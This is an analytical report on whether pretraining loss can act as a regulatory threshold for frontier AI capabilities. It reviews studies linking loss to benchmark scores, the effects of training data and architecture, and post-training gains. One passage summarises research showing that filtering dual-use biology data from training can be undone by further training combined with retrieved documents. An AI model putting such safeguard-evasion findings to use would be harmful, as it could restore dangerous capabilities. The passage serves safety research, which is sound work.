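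This makes it less likely that loss on code is a poor guide to loss in general. But it doesn't settle what happened at OpenAI, because Ivanov's study covers none of the models in the company's series. Even with a strong correlation across 19 models, one company's models could depart from the pattern, as they might if it had suddenly doubled the share of code in its training data. Ivanov also found that individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as the mixes did. OpenAI could answer Ord by measuring the same 13 models on recent prose. If loss on prose also began to fall much faster in early 2026, a shift towards code would not explain the acceleration.

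The small size of OpenAI's test set also adds uncertainty. Suppose it has 200 files, and a model's average loss varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the model's average loss across the set is then 0.3/√200, or about 0.02, which is roughly a year's progress at the earlier pace. Comparisons between models on the same files are more reliable than this suggests, because a file that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. A small set is more of a problem if the files cover only a few subjects, because improvement in those subjects would look like general improvement.

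### What a shared test would need

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. Collecting the text would probably be easier than settling several choices that would affect which company reached a limit first.

The test would have to cover many kinds of text. Paloma, an early attempt by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), measures how well a model predicts text from 546 English and code domains, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit and a range of programming languages. Researchers had commonly reported perplexity on one body of held-out text, and Paloma was designed to avoid assuming that a result on one kind of text would carry over to others. Separate scores would make an improvement confined to code easy to spot. A limit would still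 need a rule for combining the scores, because in a simple average, a domain with a high loss, such as poetry, can count for more than one with a low loss, such as code.

Paloma is also a public benchmark from 2023, so newer models may have trained on its text. Ivanov avoided this problem by using only text from after the knowledge cutoffs of all his models (the dates at which their training data ends). But fresh text has drawbacks. A model with a later cutoff will have trained on more of the names and software versions that appear in it. Some of the text will also have been generated by language models, which often makes it unusually predictable, particularly for the model that generated it. And copyright can make fresh text hard to share. Ivanov published his code but not the text he collected, and warns that anyone who collects it again may not get exactly the same data.

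Changing the text for each round would also make scores from different rounds hard to compare, because the new text might be easier or harder. One solution is to score a fixed reference model on every text. Suppose the reference model scores 0.50 bits per byte on the spring text and 0.55 on the autumn text. If one company's model scores 0.40 in spring and another's scores 0.44 in autumn, both have a loss 20% below the reference model's. The same method would help combine scores from different domains, since each would be relative to the reference model's score on that kind of text. An open-weight reference model would let anyone repeat the calculation. The reference model would have to be older than all the texts, and it would gradually become less useful as its knowledge went out of date.

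The rules would then fix the layout, the context length and the checkpoint. The organiser could distribute the files in one standard format and require every company to give its model the same number of bytes of context before each prediction. Bytes are a better unit than tokens because 8,000 tokens cover more text with some tokenizers than with others.

Loss is harder to compare when models do not predict one token after another. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company switches to multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens at once, or masked prediction, in which it fills in gaps using the text on both sides. Filling a gap is easier when the model can also see the text after it, so the losses of masked and next-token models aren't comparable. Developers of diffusion models, which start from masked or scrambled text and restore it over several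 steps, can usually calculate only an upper bound on the loss, so the actual loss may be lower and the model better at prediction.

A rule could instead measure compression. Each company would have to compress the test text with its model so that the same model could recover it exactly, and the score would be the compressed file's size in bits per byte of the original. This works for any model that can serve as a compressor, whatever order it predicts in. It would still give a poor score to a model whose design made it a bad compressor but a good starting point for post-training, so the rule would need another way to cover such models.

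## How well loss predicts what a base model can do

Even if every company measured loss the same way, loss would be a useful trigger only if it predicted what a model can do. Researchers have studied the link between loss and capability for years, mainly because developers want to know how capable a large model will be before they pay to train it. Researchers usually predict loss from compute, then predict the model's score on a task from that loss.

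### From compute to loss to task score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried both steps on a set of 104 models that they had trained themselves. For the first step they used a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to small training runs and then extend to larger ones:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest possible loss. Researchers choose the constants that best match the small runs. Gadre and colleagues used 2.4 × 10^19 operations for their small runs. They then predicted the loss of two larger models, one of which took about 300 times as much compute. Each prediction was off by 0.7%.

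Their second equation turns loss into the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ again come from fitting. Because the curve is steeper at low loss, the same drop in loss removes more errors when a model's loss is already low. Gadre and colleagues chained the two equations to predict the results of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different public collection of web text and other material. The table shows the gap between the predicted and true error rates, as a percentage of the true rate.

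| Training data | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science facts) | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts were very accurate for the average but often poor for single tasks. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would be 54% or 6%. Even the forecast of the average depended heavily on one training run. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest model they had used to fit the second equation, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

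The first step is more regular because training directly reduces loss, and because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so the quirks of individual passages largely cancel out. A task score comes from far fewer questions, usually marked right or wrong, and may depend on a small part of what the model has learned.

The first step can fail too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for very small models appear only after careful tuning of the training settings. They could not estimate the law reliably with 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate estimate. This is mostly a problem for developers planning a run, because a regulator can measure the loss once training has begun. A loss limit therefore depends much more on the second step.

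### Models that share their training data

The best evidence for the second step comes from models that differ in size but share their data, tokenizer and architecture. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and school mathematics.

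When Du and colleagues plotted score against loss for each task, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if they had the same loss. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters each, followed the same pattern. Meta's LLaMA models did too, except for the largest one early in its training.

On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell, with correlations between the two of −0.96 to −0.99. The other four tasks were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

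Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had described abilities as emergent if larger models have them and smaller ones do not. Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the loss at which the ability appears, and f(L) rises as loss falls further. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, one of them the probability the model gives to the correct option. They did this because other researchers had suspected that such thresholds came from all-or-nothing marking, which hides a model's gradual progress towards the right answer.

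This supports Pachocki's view that new abilities can appear once loss is low enough, but it also shows that the threshold is hard to predict. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks, so a researcher who had seen only those models could not have told at what loss performance would start to improve. The value of 2.2 also can't be applied to OpenAI's loss figures, because it depends on the corpus and tokenizer. Du and colleagues add that there is no guarantee of further thresholds in larger models.

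Two models with the same loss can have the same abilities even if nobody can predict what a model with a lower loss can do. Lourie and colleagues call this match between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They cite 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that it held across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Under that condition, a loss limit would cap the abilities of base models.

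### Models from different developers

An industry-wide limit would also have to work for models with different training data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024) compared 31 public base models, some of them specialised in code or mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, always with the same context length. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

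Among the general-purpose models, average compression and average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. That is small, given that rewording a test's instructions can change a score by several points. Two models with unusual architectures also lay close to the line.

Huang and colleagues call the relationship between compression and benchmark scores a "universal principle", which is too strong. The relationship depends on how well the text matches the task. It was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU alone, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. OpenAI's series uses only code, so it is better evidence about programming than about other abilities.

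The exceptions are also a problem for regulators. Huang and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen models when fitting the line for mathematics because the models had probably been trained on benchmark questions, and they scored higher than their compression predicted. DeepSeek's coding models also did better than predicted, perhaps because their private training data was close to the test tasks. Researchers looking for a general relationship can reasonably exclude such models, but regulators can't, because a developer could use similar data to teach a model a dangerous task.

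The study also included only well-trained models, because results from weaker ones are noisy. It therefore left out the range in which an ability first appears, where Du and colleagues found their thresholds.

The small size of OpenAI's test set may not be a problem. Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis of knowledge with web text samples of different sizes, and the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters. A company can easily collect that much text, although a sample from a few similar files might need to be larger.

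These models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 72 billion parameters. Ivanov studied 19 newer open-weight models and found that base-model loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. However, release date accounts for part of that fit, and the scores are for the post-trained models rather than the base models. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also warns against assuming that a relationship found in ordinary language holds equally for code, which has strict rules and expresses abstract ideas through formal structures such as functions and classes.

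### Why lower loss can mean a wrong answer

A regulator usually worries about a particular ability, but performance on a single task is much harder to predict than an average across tasks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace part of the problem to how multiple-choice tests convert probabilities into scores. They tested five families of open models on 12 benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. They did not use average loss, but their reasoning also applies to it, because loss generally falls as compute rises within a family.

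The calculation starts with the model's loss on the correct answer, which reflects the probability the model assigns to that answer among everything it could write next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this loss followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions.

The test then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the test marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability, which weakens the correlations further.

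An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 57% | 43% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has the lower loss but gets the question wrong because it gives one wrong option a higher probability than the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, even when the probability on the correct option was the same, the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

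Asking more questions does not necessarily solve this. When probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is competing with the correct answer, so there is no reason for these shifts to cancel out. Partial credit helps only a little, because it also depends on the wrong options. A benchmark's total score can still improve steadily as loss falls, as Du and colleagues found, but many individual answers will change less predictably.

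### How many tasks follow loss?

Gadre and colleagues had 46 tasks but based their main forecast on the 17 on which at least one small model had scored 10 points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, as loss fell, some scores got worse, some rose and then fell, some jumped suddenly, and others varied erratically or showed no trend.

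The choice of test text could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when they measured loss on code.

They also compared results on ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' experiments and another study. Three showed clearly different trends in the two studies. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this was because one study's models had losses too similar to show a trend, while the other study covered a wider range of losses and found one.

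The 39% figure isn't an estimate of the share of all abilities that follow loss. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for any of the models, so their flat lines might have turned upwards later. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. But a regulator who wants to know when a new ability will appear has much the same problem as a researcher trying to tell whether and when one of those flat lines will turn upwards.

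Newer work tries to forecast task scores without relying on average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on a model's earlier task scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. Those probabilities contain information that averaging removes. Developers could use such a forecast to decide when to test, but it would be harder to write into a rule than a model's average loss on one text.

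*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that, for models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple law predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from compute, without using loss. Loss may therefore add little to what compute already predicts when a developer only scales up an unchanged method. Loss should be more useful than compute when the method improves, but if the improvement comes from new data, the evidence that equal loss means equal ability no longer applies.

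### A strong correlation can leave a wide error

Even when loss and ability are closely correlated across a group of models, models at the single loss value where a threshold is set can still have quite different abilities.

Suppose researchers give a hacking test to a large group of models, with invented numbers throughout. The models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.10, their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between the two is −0.95. On the best-fitting straight line, the score rises 19 points for each 0.10 that loss falls. Scores still vary around this line with a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 6.2 points, so about 95% of models with the same loss will score within 12 points of the prediction.

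By comparison, a drop in loss from 0.70 to 0.68, the full width of Pachocki's window, would raise the predicted score by only 3.8 points. A model with a loss of 0.70 could easily outscore one with a loss of 0.68.

Suppose that a score of 60 is dangerous, and that a regulator sets the limit at the loss where the line predicts 50. About one in 20 models at the limit would score above 60. To reduce this to one in 1,000, the regulator would have to set the limit where the line predicts about 41, at a loss about 0.05 higher. Developers improving at the pace of OpenAI's models in 2026 would reach that limit almost four months earlier.

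The correlation would also look much weaker among the leading models, as happened with BoolQ, because their losses are more alike. If their losses had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the same line and scatter would give a correlation of only −0.52.

Huang and colleagues' typical error was smaller, at 3.1 points, but that was for an average over 12 benchmarks and models that already existed. A limit meant to stop development before a dangerous ability appears has to be set at a loss that few or no models have reached. Its designers would have to extend the line beyond their data, and a high correlation among earlier models does not show that the line stays straight.

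### Biological, cyber and research abilities

No published study appears to plot the loss of base models against their scores on tests of biological, cyber or autonomous research ability. The closest forecasts use other measures. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict the test scores. Outside researchers could hardly have used loss for the leading companies' models, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their loss series until late 2026.

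Some general benchmarks cover subjects close to the relevant ones. Schaeffer and colleagues included MMLU's questions on virology and computer security, and found that correlations with compute generally weakened across their benchmarks in the way described above. But these are exam questions, and a model can answer virology questions well and still be unable to help someone work out why a laboratory procedure failed.

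Earlier methods for predicting task scores had also not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). These harder reasoning tasks are probably closer to dangerous work than HellaSwag's questions about everyday scenes.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines models trained on chemical data instead of ordinary text. Their loss fell steadily as the models and training data grew, but on some tasks loss alone did not predict performance. The largest model had only about 200 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose models.

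General benchmarks are a reasonable guide to a model's factual knowledge. Both Du and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that scores on trivia questions followed loss closely, so a model with a lower loss will probably also know more about pathogens and software flaws, unless its developer has removed such material from the training data. But a regulator can't infer from this how much a novice could achieve with the model's help.

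Average loss can also hide a large change in a small subject. If one token in 10,000 in the test text concerns virology, and a model's loss on those tokens falls by one nat, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats. Measuring loss separately on virology papers and on security research would reveal such a change. Huang and colleagues' finding that the text should match the task suggests that these losses would predict performance on dangerous tasks better than loss on general code would, but someone would still have to check this by testing models on those tasks.

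Long tasks are harder to forecast than knowledge. Gadre and colleagues discuss a simplified case in which a model has to produce an exact sequence of ℓ tokens. If its average loss on them is L, its chance of success is:

e^(−Lℓ)

A model's chance of producing an exact 100-token sequence is 0.7% at a loss of 0.05 per token, 5% at 0.03 and 37% at 0.01. As loss falls smoothly, success stays rare for a long time and then rises steeply. A real cyberattack or research project leaves more room for error, because there are many ways to succeed and a model can correct its mistakes. But many steps must still go right, so a similar late rise is plausible and would be hard to predict from earlier models' scores.

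Companies could start to fill this gap with results they already have. OpenAI has loss figures for 13 base models and has tested many of its finished models for biological and cyber abilities. Publishing both sets of results together would show whether dangerous abilities increased as loss fell, although post-training would account for part of any increase.

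## When equal loss means unequal ability

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar pretraining losses, as Mowshowitz notes, although they belong to different generations. Much of the difference between the finished models probably comes from post-training, so we can learn little from them about how much two base models can differ at the same loss. To find that out, researchers train their own models and vary the size, architecture, data or training procedure.

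### Size and architecture

In an artificial language, researchers know the true probability of every token, and therefore the lowest loss any model can reach. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used two such languages, plus text generated by an existing language model. They trained models with 2 to 730 million parameters to fill in masked words, stopping when the loss was almost as low as possible. Then they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to do a new task. At the same loss, larger models did better on the new task than smaller ones, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text.

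Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that many different parameter settings give the same predictions. A small change to the parameters barely raises the loss at some settings, which they call flat, but raises it sharply at others. They prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training drifts towards flatter settings once the loss stops falling, and they argue that a larger model has flatter settings available. In one of the artificial languages, their measure of sharpness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

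This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose models of different sizes scored the same at the same loss. But they trained on real text, where models are normally well above the lowest possible loss, and they tested their models directly instead of training classifiers on them. Liu and colleagues found the largest differences close to the minimum. If they are right, loss will become a worse guide to ability as models approach that minimum, and nobody knows how close the leading models are.

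Architecture can also affect which abilities a model has at a given loss. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a block of the network with several parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore store many more parameters than it uses for any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models on memorization and reasoning. To test memorization, they trained models on phone books of up to 3 million invented names and numbers, and recorded the largest book each model could recall with more than 90% accuracy. How much a model could recall depended on its total number of parameters, even when it used only 2 of its 64 experts for each token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model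 ten times that size. To test reasoning, they had the models find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

Jelassi and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. In a simplified one-layer setting, a dense model needs roughly n parameters to memorize n random examples, while a mixture-of-experts model needs only about √(nm) active parameters, where m is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). With a million examples and a width of 100, the mixture-of-experts model needs about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But they also prove that a model that is too narrow cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has.

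They then trained both kinds of model on about 65 billion tokens of English or mathematical text and compared models that had the same perplexity. The mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions correctly, while the two designs did about equally well on common sense and mathematics. A model can lower its loss by memorizing facts or by reasoning better, and the extra experts seem to help more with memorizing.

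A mixture-of-experts model at a loss limit would therefore probably store more facts about pathogens than a dense model at the same limit, but be no better at planning an experiment. Many leading models already use the mixture-of-experts design, so this effect may create only modest differences among them. It would matter more if regulators had set the limit using experiments on dense models.

For diffusion language models, the calculated loss is usually only an upper bound on the true loss. In one common design, the model restores hidden tokens in a random order. The probability of a text is then the average of its probabilities under every possible order, and there are too many orders to calculate. Developers can instead average the loss over a sample of orders, but this tends to overstate the true loss.

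Suppose a diffusion model can predict the words of a short text in only two orders, and gives the text a probability of 0.20 in one and 0.05 in the other. The average probability is 0.125, so the true loss on the whole text is 2.08. The losses for the two orders are 1.61 and 3.00, which average 2.30. If an ordinary model also has a loss of 2.30, the two look equal, but the diffusion model predicts the text better. A limit based on the averaged loss would therefore let the diffusion model's developer reach a higher level of ability before triggering it.

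### Training data

Training data has a larger effect than architecture in most of these experiments. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some with no code and some with nothing else. They found that a model's loss on its own kind of training text predicts its loss on other text through a simple curve:

L_other = K·(L_train − E_train)^κ + E_other

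E_train is the lowest possible loss on the training text. E_other is the loss the model would still have on the other text after unlimited training on the training text. K and κ come from fitting the curve to results. The largest of the 528 models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the predictions still worked well for models trained with 20 times the compute.

If κ is greater than 1, improvements on the training text bring smaller and smaller improvements elsewhere. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this when they took models trained on web text with little or no code and tested them on pure code. The models kept getting better at English but improved little at code, and E_other was well above the loss that direct training on code could reach. If a limit were based on loss on code, which is what OpenAI measured, a company that trained on little code could improve its model's grasp of other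 subjects for a long time before the model reached the limit.

On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1, so the same fall in training loss reduced a model's loss on the correct answers more when training loss was already near its minimum. In an invented, strongly curved example with K = 2 and κ = 0.5, reducing training loss from 0.64 to 0.49 above its minimum lowers the loss on the correct answers by 0.2. Reducing it from 0.16 to 0.01 above the minimum, also a fall of 0.15, lowers the loss on the correct answers by 0.6, three times as much.

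In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what makes one model's curve differ from another's. The models varied in data, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length and training settings. Changing the data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset moved it slightly. The other changes had little or no effect.

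Two of their models show how much the data can matter. Both have the Llama design and 417 million parameters, and both had read about 8 billion tokens. One learned from C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other from FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for their educational value. Their average loss on five sets of ordinary text was the same, but their losses on the correct answers to test questions were not:

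| | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, average of five sets | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average of the five tests | 4.04 | 4.78 |

The model trained on educational pages was better at exams and science, and the other was slightly better at questions about everyday situations. Most of the difference in their average scores came from MMLU. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead kept the data the same and compared Llama with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, average test loss differed by at most 0.18 across six pairs of models.

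Mayilvahanan and colleagues think it is hard to argue that other architectures would meaningfully change the relationship. This goes too far, because their experiments covered Llama, GPT and Mamba models but not mixture-of-experts models, which Jelassi and colleagues found to store more knowledge at the same perplexity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do mention another possible exception, a training method that deepens a model in stages and changes the accuracy it reaches at a given perplexity.

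A shared limit would therefore let companies with different data mixes build models with different abilities. A company that trained heavily on textbooks and scientific papers could reach the limit with a model that had much more scientific knowledge than a rival's. Regulators could choose a limit strict enough for the riskiest mix, but that would stop other companies earlier than necessary. Or they could set a separate limit for each company, if they knew how each company's loss translated into ability.

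Companies could estimate part of this with little compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted losses on a new dataset by combining results from another dataset with as few as eight models trained on the new one. Their predictions were substantially better than those from fitting the eight models alone. A company could do the same before a large run to forecast how a new data mix would change its model's loss on science or security text. The regulator would have to check that the small runs used the same mix as the large one.

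Separate limits would also need frequent revision. Patel and Han found that better data was the main source of progress in pretraining, so a company is likely to change its data mix with each generation.

### Dangerous knowledge

A company can also change its training data to make a model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). They listed key terms from about 24,000 biology documents and removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, they applied this rule only in the main part of training. In the final stage, they passed flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless.

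O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, such as virology and genetic engineering methods. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models with post-training safeguards.

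The filter had changed the base models' knowledge, but average loss on code or general text would probably not reflect most of the change. A limit based on that loss would stop a developer that had removed dangerous knowledge at about the same point as one that had not.

Removing the knowledge doesn't make a model harmless, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt or found with a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with retrieved documents. A filtered model with low general loss may therefore still be a concern, because it may be better at using a paper it is given.

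Average loss can also miss a hazard that a developer adds. Suppose a company replaces 2% of its training text with virology papers and laboratory protocols, which have no direct effect on how well the model predicts code. If the data term in the scaling law, B/D^β, accounts for 0.10 of the model's loss on code and β is 0.3, having 2% less of the other text raises that loss by about 0.0006. The higher loss moves the model very slightly further from the limit, even though the company has taught it a dangerous subject.

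Loss measured separately on virology papers should be unusually high for the filtered model and unusually low for the specialist one. But a regulator would have to choose the hazardous subjects in advance, which makes loss much less appealing as a warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

Biological sequence models need a separate measure. They learn to predict DNA or proteins, so their tokens may be the four letters of DNA or the 20 common amino acids that make up proteins. Guessing at random gives a loss of 1.39 with four letters and 3.00 with 20 amino acids. A loss of 0.70 on DNA can't be compared with a loss of 0.70 on code, and a model that has seen only DNA can't usefully be tested on code.

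A regulator could measure such a model's loss on DNA sequences held out of training, but the average might again hide a dangerous improvement. If most of the test sequences come from bacteria, plants and animals, the average will barely change when the model gets much better at predicting the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The regulator would also have to find out how well a model with a given loss performs biological tasks, and the results for chemical language models suggest that loss alone may not be enough to predict this.

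### Training procedure

Models with the same architecture, data and loss can still differ in ability if they are trained differently. Liu and colleagues trained one model with 235 million parameters normally, and another with an extra objective designed to make its internal representations less useful without worsening its predictions. Their losses were almost identical, at 3.204 and 3.206. On one task, a classifier trained on the normal model's activations was right 49.2% of the time. A classifier trained on the other model's activations was right 42.3% of the time, which was worse than the result for a normally trained model with 9 million parameters.

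They also built a classifier directly on the true probabilities, as if a model had stored the correct prediction for every context in a table. Such a model has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but scored only 39.7% on the same task. A normally trained model apparently learns something about the structure of the language that its predictions alone don't contain.

Liu and colleagues found that their models continued to improve on new tasks with more pretraining, even after the loss had stopped falling. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that more pretraining harmed a real language model, OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. After the same kind of training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

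Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They found that longer pretraining made the model's parameters more sensitive to change, so later training did more damage to what the model had already learned. Liu and colleagues also thought sensitivity to small changes mattered, but in their experiments more training reduced it. The difference may be due to their use of simplified languages and models with near-minimal loss.

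The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, also seems to affect overtraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines this link and cites earlier work that found benefits for later fine-tuning when developers did not reduce the learning rate during pretraining. Reducing it usually lowers the final loss, so a developer that skipped this step could have a base model with a higher loss but a better finished model.

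A model trained past the best point for post-training would be closer to a loss limit but less capable in use, so the limit would stop the less capable model. The evidence for this comes from an extreme case. OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe about 20 as common practice. Large models are usually trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B, so they may not reach this point.

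### Compared with the gap between generations

The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effect of data and the progress from one model generation to the next. They also trained slightly smaller Llama models (365 million parameters) on the same two datasets. Increasing the size to 417 million parameters lowered average loss on ordinary text from 3.67 to 3.58 for both datasets. It lowered average loss on the five tests by 0.32 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and by 0.14 for those trained on C4.

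At those rates, loss on ordinary text would have to fall by another 0.2 to 0.5, or 6% to 13%, to improve test results as much as switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu did. MMLU accounts for much of that fall, and its scores were erratic in these small models. Without MMLU, the equivalent fall is 3% to 5%. By comparison, the figures from overfeed.news imply that OpenAI's loss fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 16% below GPT-4's.

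Changing the data was therefore worth between half a generation and one and a half generations of progress. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the models were tiny and the percentages come from different texts. The differences between Llama and Mamba were much smaller, and overtraining changed OLMo-1B's benchmark results by only a few per cent.

Leading developers' datasets probably differ less from each other than C4 does from FineWeb-Edu, because they all combine web text, code, books and scientific material. Ivanov's results support this. Controlling for loss and release date reduced the standard deviation of capability scores by about two-thirds, even though the remaining variation also included differences in post-training.

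Pretraining loss can therefore separate general-purpose models that are a generation or two apart, but it is too coarse to rank close rivals. Pachocki's window is 3% wide, no larger than the low end of the estimated effect of data. A shared limit might need a safety margin of about 5%, or 0.035 at a loss of 0.70. That is over a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but less than three months at its pace since. Such a margin would not work for dangerous knowledge, because a developer can add or remove that knowledge with almost no change in average loss.

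## What later training adds at the same loss

At the same pretraining loss, finished models can differ much more than base models do. A developer may keep improving a model for months after pretraining ends, and Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss does not measure these gains.

### How a model improves after pretraining

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of maths problem in one attempt out of ten. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many such problems, checks the answers, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model might then succeed eight times out of ten, although the base model's recorded loss has not changed.

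The model can also improve, with no change in its pretraining loss, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model that has to answer at once is right 5% of the time. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will solve the problem 67% of the time (0.98^20). If reinforcement learning then raises its accuracy on each step to 99.5%, it will solve the problem 90% of the time.

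Some gains need no further training. A programmer can run a model several times and keep a version of the code that passes the tests. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of passing, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one that passes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that controlling how long a model thinks, even by crude means, should change its performance without changing its parameters. What a model can do at a given loss therefore depends partly on how much compute its user devotes to running it.

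*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 public studies and system reports. It calls post-training a primary driver of recent progress in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.
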